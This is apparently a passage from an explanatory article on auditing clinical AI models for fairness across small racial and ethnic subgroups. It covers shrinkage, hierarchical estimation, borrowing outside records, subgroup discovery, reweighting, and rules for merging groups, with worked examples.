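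Suppose the average false negative rate (FNR) is 20% and the groups' true FNRs have a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that the model misses 40% of the patients with the condition in each of three groups of different sizes. The variance due to chance in a group's observed FNR is roughly 0.20 × 0.80 divided by the number of patients in that group with the condition.

| Patients with the condition | Measured FNR | w | Adjusted FNR |
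|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 0.24 | 24.8% |
| 200 | 40% | 0.76 | 35.2% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 0.97 | 39.4% |

Shrinkage improves the estimate for most small groups. If the group of 20 had a true FNR of 22%, its measured FNR would typically be off by about 9 points and its adjusted FNR by less than 3. But if its true FNR were 40%, the adjustment would increase the typical error from 11 points to about 15, because the adjusted figure would usually be close to 25%. Shrinkage therefore works worst for groups with FNRs far above average, which an audit most needs to find. This group would pass an audit that allowed a 5-point difference from the average, even though the model missed its patients twice as often as average.

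An auditor could pull the false negative rate for Korean patients toward the average for all patients or the average for Asian patients, and the results might differ considerably. Publishing the raw counts beside the adjusted figures lets readers see how much of each estimate comes from the group's own data.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) developed a more flexible version in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. Their method predicts each group's error rate from race, age, gender and medical facts such as earlier hospital visits, but can still give a group its own value if the data support one. They tested it on a model that predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to the hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the full population, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and compared each estimate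 with the group's value in the full population.

The samples had 32 groups defined by race, age and gender, and nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients. One group, Hispanic women aged 80 or over, had six. The new method and two simpler forms of shrinkage were much more accurate than separate calculations for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The new method also made the confidence intervals up to 20% narrower, and they still contained the true value at least as often as they should.

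Even so, the researchers could not detect any difference in false negative rate between the groups. They concluded that the sample was too small, not that the model worked equally well for everyone. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) also found hierarchical estimates dependable. Its hierarchical method beat raw rates on every dataset tested but was never the most accurate method.

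### Borrowing data on other patients

A hospital usually has records for many patients whom the model never scored. In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) tried to use such records to audit a model that helped a Midwestern health system decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. A transfer might prevent the outcome that the model predicts, so they estimated the model's error rates in predicting what would have happened without a transfer.

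The researchers had earlier sorted patients into White, Black and "all other races", and they acknowledged that the last group was of little use. This time they separated 3,649 patients into five groups, using a formula that starts from the FNR for everyone:

Group FNR = overall FNR × (group's share of missed patients / group's share of all patients with the condition)

For example, if the overall FNR is 20%, and a group makes up 6% of the missed patients but 4% of all patients with the condition, its FNR is 20% × 6 / 4 = 30%. The method estimates the group's share of patients with the condition (4% here) from the characteristics of all patients, instead of counting only the group's own patients with the condition. Records from outside the audit can help even if they include no prediction or outcome, because they show which characteristics are common in each group.

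The researchers had 8,449 outside records, but their procedure gave them a weight of only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so almost all the improvement came from the new formula. It considerably narrowed the interval for Black patients, only 11 of whom were missed cases. For the about 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the older method gave an implausible FNR of 100% and no interval. The new method gave a more reasonable estimate, but its interval ran from 0% to 100%.

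The method assumes that race adds no information about a patient's risk once the other recorded characteristics are known. This is a strong assumption for a fairness audit. In the Boston study, risk differed between granular groups even among patients with the same urgency rating. The researchers report that their estimates held up in simulations that violated the assumption, but an auditor should still check it where the data allow.

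### Searching without race labels

Software can also search for groups of patients for whom a model performs poorly. *FairTree* (2026) presents one such method. In simulations with 500 people, its better test still had high power when the smaller group had 100 members.

Other methods do not need recorded characteristics. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested one on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The method sorted 22,281 test images into 15 groups, using the model's predictions and numerical descriptions of the images. The researchers then compared these groups with 17 groups defined by recorded facts such as race, sex and the angle of the X-ray.

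| Measure | Groups found by software | Groups from recorded facts |
|---|---|---|
| FNR | 2% to 90% | 40% to 61% |
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |

The wide range of FNRs is partly a result of the method. The software used the model's predictions to form the groups, so it could put patients with high scores together, and the model would miss very few cases among them. This happened in the group with an FNR of 2%, where the model also flagged 98% of the patients without an enlarged heart. The difference between the two approaches was much smaller for AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

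The groups mostly reflected how the image was taken and whether the patient had tubes or other devices in view. Only one group was significantly linked to a racial or ethnic category (Pacific Islander), and the researchers could not fully explain several others. Yet the audit by race found that the model missed 57% of White patients with the condition and 40% of Black patients with it, and wrongly flagged 6% of White patients without the condition and 11% of Black patients without it. This kind of search can find problems that no race field would reveal, but it cannot replace an audit by race. Auditors who use it should search for groups in one set of patients and measure the gaps in another, because otherwise the software may select groups on which the model did badly by chance.

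### Why a real gap need not mean an unfair model

A precise estimate can show that a gap between groups exists without explaining its cause. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates that even the best possible model will usually have different error rates in groups with different patterns of disease.

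Suppose a model correctly estimates that some patients have a 10% risk of a disease and others a 50% risk, and it flags only those at 50%. Two groups have 1,000 patients each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk, not flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Patients with a 50% risk, flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Patients with the disease | 300 | 180 |
| Of these, missed | 50 | 80 |
| FNR | 17% | 44% |
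| FPR | 36% | 12% |

The risk estimates are equally accurate in both groups, but the false negative rate (FNR) is 27 percentage points higher in Group B because more of its cases occur among low-risk patients. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to match Group B's mix of characteristics, then comparing its FNR with Group B's. Here the reweighted FNR would also be 44%, so the difference in risk factors explains the gap.

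Reweighting can explain the gap even if a better model would reduce it. For example, the model might lack a blood test that would have identified many of the 80 missed patients in Group B. If doctors often fail to diagnose the disease in Group B, the outcome data will be wrong, and neither the original nor the reweighted comparison will reveal the error. A hospital may also decide that missing 44% of a group's cases is unacceptable whatever the reason.

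The auditor also has to choose the right characteristics to adjust for. *KAISEN* shows how a bad choice can go unnoticed, using a different tool designed to identify the cause of a gap. In 48 simulated runs, the model relied on misleading data about a disadvantaged group, but the researchers deliberately had the tool examine unrelated variables. The tool reported no important disparity in 36 runs and wrongly attributed the gap to errors in the outcome data in the other 12.

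### When merging is defensible

If a group is too small for any of these methods to give a useful result, merging it with others may be reasonable. The auditor should give a specific reason for merging, such as too few patients with the condition or a risk of identifying someone. A small sample is not enough of a reason on its own if the merged group is also too small, as in the breast cancer study with nine non-White patients.

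The auditor should also fix the rule for combining groups before seeing the model's errors. For example, if a granular group has fewer than 50 patients with the condition, the auditor could combine it with the rest of its coarse group. This would put a small Korean group with other Asian patients instead of in a catch-all "other" group. An auditor who repeats the audit every year should keep the same groups even if one crosses the limit, so that the results stay comparable. Adu Bonsu, who combined granular race labels to match two databases, recommends publishing the full mapping with the code so that others can reproduce it.

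The report should list how many patients in each group have the condition. Wastvedt and colleagues did part of this in the COVID-19 study. They explained that they grouped Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients with Asian patients because there were only 14 of the former. Since the combined group had about 150 people, readers can tell that its result mostly describes Asian patients.

An auditor who merges small groups should check that they do not differ greatly. When the groups are small, a test that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that they are similar. If a model misses 9 of 40 sick patients in one group and 11 of 40 in another, the rates are 22.5% and 27.5%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −14 to +24 points. The merged false negative rate of 25% could hide a large gap. The auditor should report that interval and look for outside evidence, such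 as results from larger hospitals. Au and colleagues found that the PREVENT base equation erred in opposite directions for Asian patients and Pacific Islanders, which is a reason not to merge those groups, at least for heart disease.

If the groups fail this check, or are too small to check, the auditor can keep them separate and publish only the counts, provided the counts do not identify anyone. A count such as 4 missed patients out of 9 is too small to support a conclusion about fairness, but another hospital can combine it with its own counts.
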